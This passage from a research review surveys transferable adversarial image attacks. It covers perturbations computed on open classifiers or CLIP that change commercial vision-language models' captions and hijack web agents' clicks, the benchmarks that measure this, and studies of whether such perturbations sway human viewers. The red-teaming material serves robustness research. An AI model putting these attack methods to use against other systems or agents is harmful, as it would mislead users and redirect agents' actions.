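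*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples from GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, queried through their normal web pages. All three models described an altered image of a panda as a dog. When the original was a waterbird and the target was a pair of scissors, the change was less complete, and descriptions shifted towards metallic or scissor-like features.

Untargeted attacks are easier than targeted ones, as they are with classifiers. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) computed gradients using only a ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier. Iterated sign steps with momentum changed the captions of six commercial models in 30.8% of cases on average, and those of GPT-5.2 in 36.3%. The best method tested reached 84.3% on Grok.

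Results for open models also vary widely. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) paired original and target pictures at random and reported targeted success above 45% for Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, a small open model, at the larger budgets. In *Chain of Attack* (2024), larger models resisted black-box attacks better than smaller ones. But the high success rates on leading commercial models suggest that size alone does not protect a model against stronger attacks.

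### Agents that use images

A web agent uses a language model to carry out tasks in a browser. Many agents use a vision-language model to interpret product pictures before they rank items or click, so a wrong description can lead to a wrong action. The action may still be right, because the agent also uses the page's text and the website may have shrunk the picture.

Researchers measure attacks on agents by the actions the agents complete. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024) introduced a set of 200 tasks in realistic web environments. In each task, the attacker's goal differs from the user's. The paper measures how often an agent achieves the user's goal without an attack and how often it achieves the attacker's goal under attack. The set focuses on tasks that agents can complete when they aren't attacked, so that ordinary failures don't count as resistance.

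*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) tested an agent on 13 websites, from the user's request to the end of the task, with an altered image at one decision point. The attack succeeded substantially more often than an earlier method called Chameleon. The main comparison used page layouts that the attacker had already optimised for, which favours the attacker. The paper suggests that the effect may be weaker on sites with small thumbnails, and for requests that depend more on written attributes, such as a babysitter's experience, than on appearance.

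*Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025) also used CLIP models to produce its perturbations. It attributes their transfer to the embedding structure that CLIP's training creates, which other models inherit when they use similar encoders.

### Human viewers

Researchers can't backpropagate through a person, but they can compute a perturbation on networks and test whether it transfers to people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), viewers saw altered pictures very briefly, and most made more errors than on the original pictures. As a control, the experimenters flipped each perturbation vertically before adding it, which preserved its size and general appearance but broke its alignment with the picture.

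Another early study, *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), asked people to guess the labels that networks give to misleading images. In one experiment, 87% of participants picked the network's label more often than chance, although the attack had altered only about 2% of the pixels, near the border. A reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, attributed much of the agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. With better controls, agreement fell to near chance. These experiments also often used conspicuous patterns, so they provide little evidence about changes that look like faint noise.

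Veerabadran and colleagues tested smaller changes and gave viewers unlimited time. In three experiments, each with about 390 participants, people saw two altered versions of the same picture and chose the one that looked more like a given class. For example, they might pick the more cat-like of two versions of an omelette picture. The L-infinity budgets were 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels of the 8-bit scale.

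The experiments differed in what the second picture contained:

- a perturbation that made the picture less like its own class, such as a less cat-like cat;
- the same perturbation as the first picture, but flipped from left to right;
- a perturbation towards a third class.

Each comparison has a possible flaw. In the first, the perturbation could have sharpened one cat and blurred the other. In the second, the unflipped perturbation distorted the picture more noticeably, though a control experiment indicated that people weren't choosing by distortion. The third rules out both explanations, because people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on which class the question named. However, "which omelette is more cat-like?" is an odd question, and people may interpret it differently.

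In all three experiments, people's choices were slightly biased in the direction the networks predicted. Averaged over the budgets, people in the first experiment made the predicted choice 3 to 5 percentage points more often than the 50% expected from guessing, and people in the other two made it 5 to 7 points more often (95% confidence intervals). The bias grew with the budget but was detectable even at 2 levels. In the third experiment at that budget, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time, while a network that had not helped to create the perturbations made it 85.3% of the time. When people had to name the class of a single altered picture, they made few errors even at a budget of 16 levels.

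People also tended to find perturbations from an attention-based network more like the target class than those from a convolutional network when choosing between the two at a budget of 16. The attention-based network's perturbations followed the edges in the picture more closely.

Larger changes computed on adversarially trained networks have much stronger effects on people. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports an experiment in which people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine animal categories. When the L2 norm of the change was limited to 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. For a 224 by 224 colour image, that limit allows a typical change of about 20 levels per pixel value, well above the limits in Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments. Small changes computed on ordinary networks had hardly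 any effect.

Such results do not show that robust networks classify pictures as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator, but no gradients, to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers tested agreed with people about half the time. Their average had to be near 50%, because any answer agrees with exactly one of the two classifiers, but one could have done better than the others, and none clearly did. In a fairer comparison, 17 robust models that were not used to make the pictures agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

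Neither study repeated Veerabadran and colleagues' comparison of nearly identical pictures, so the evidence for a bias at 2 levels still comes from that team's own experiments.
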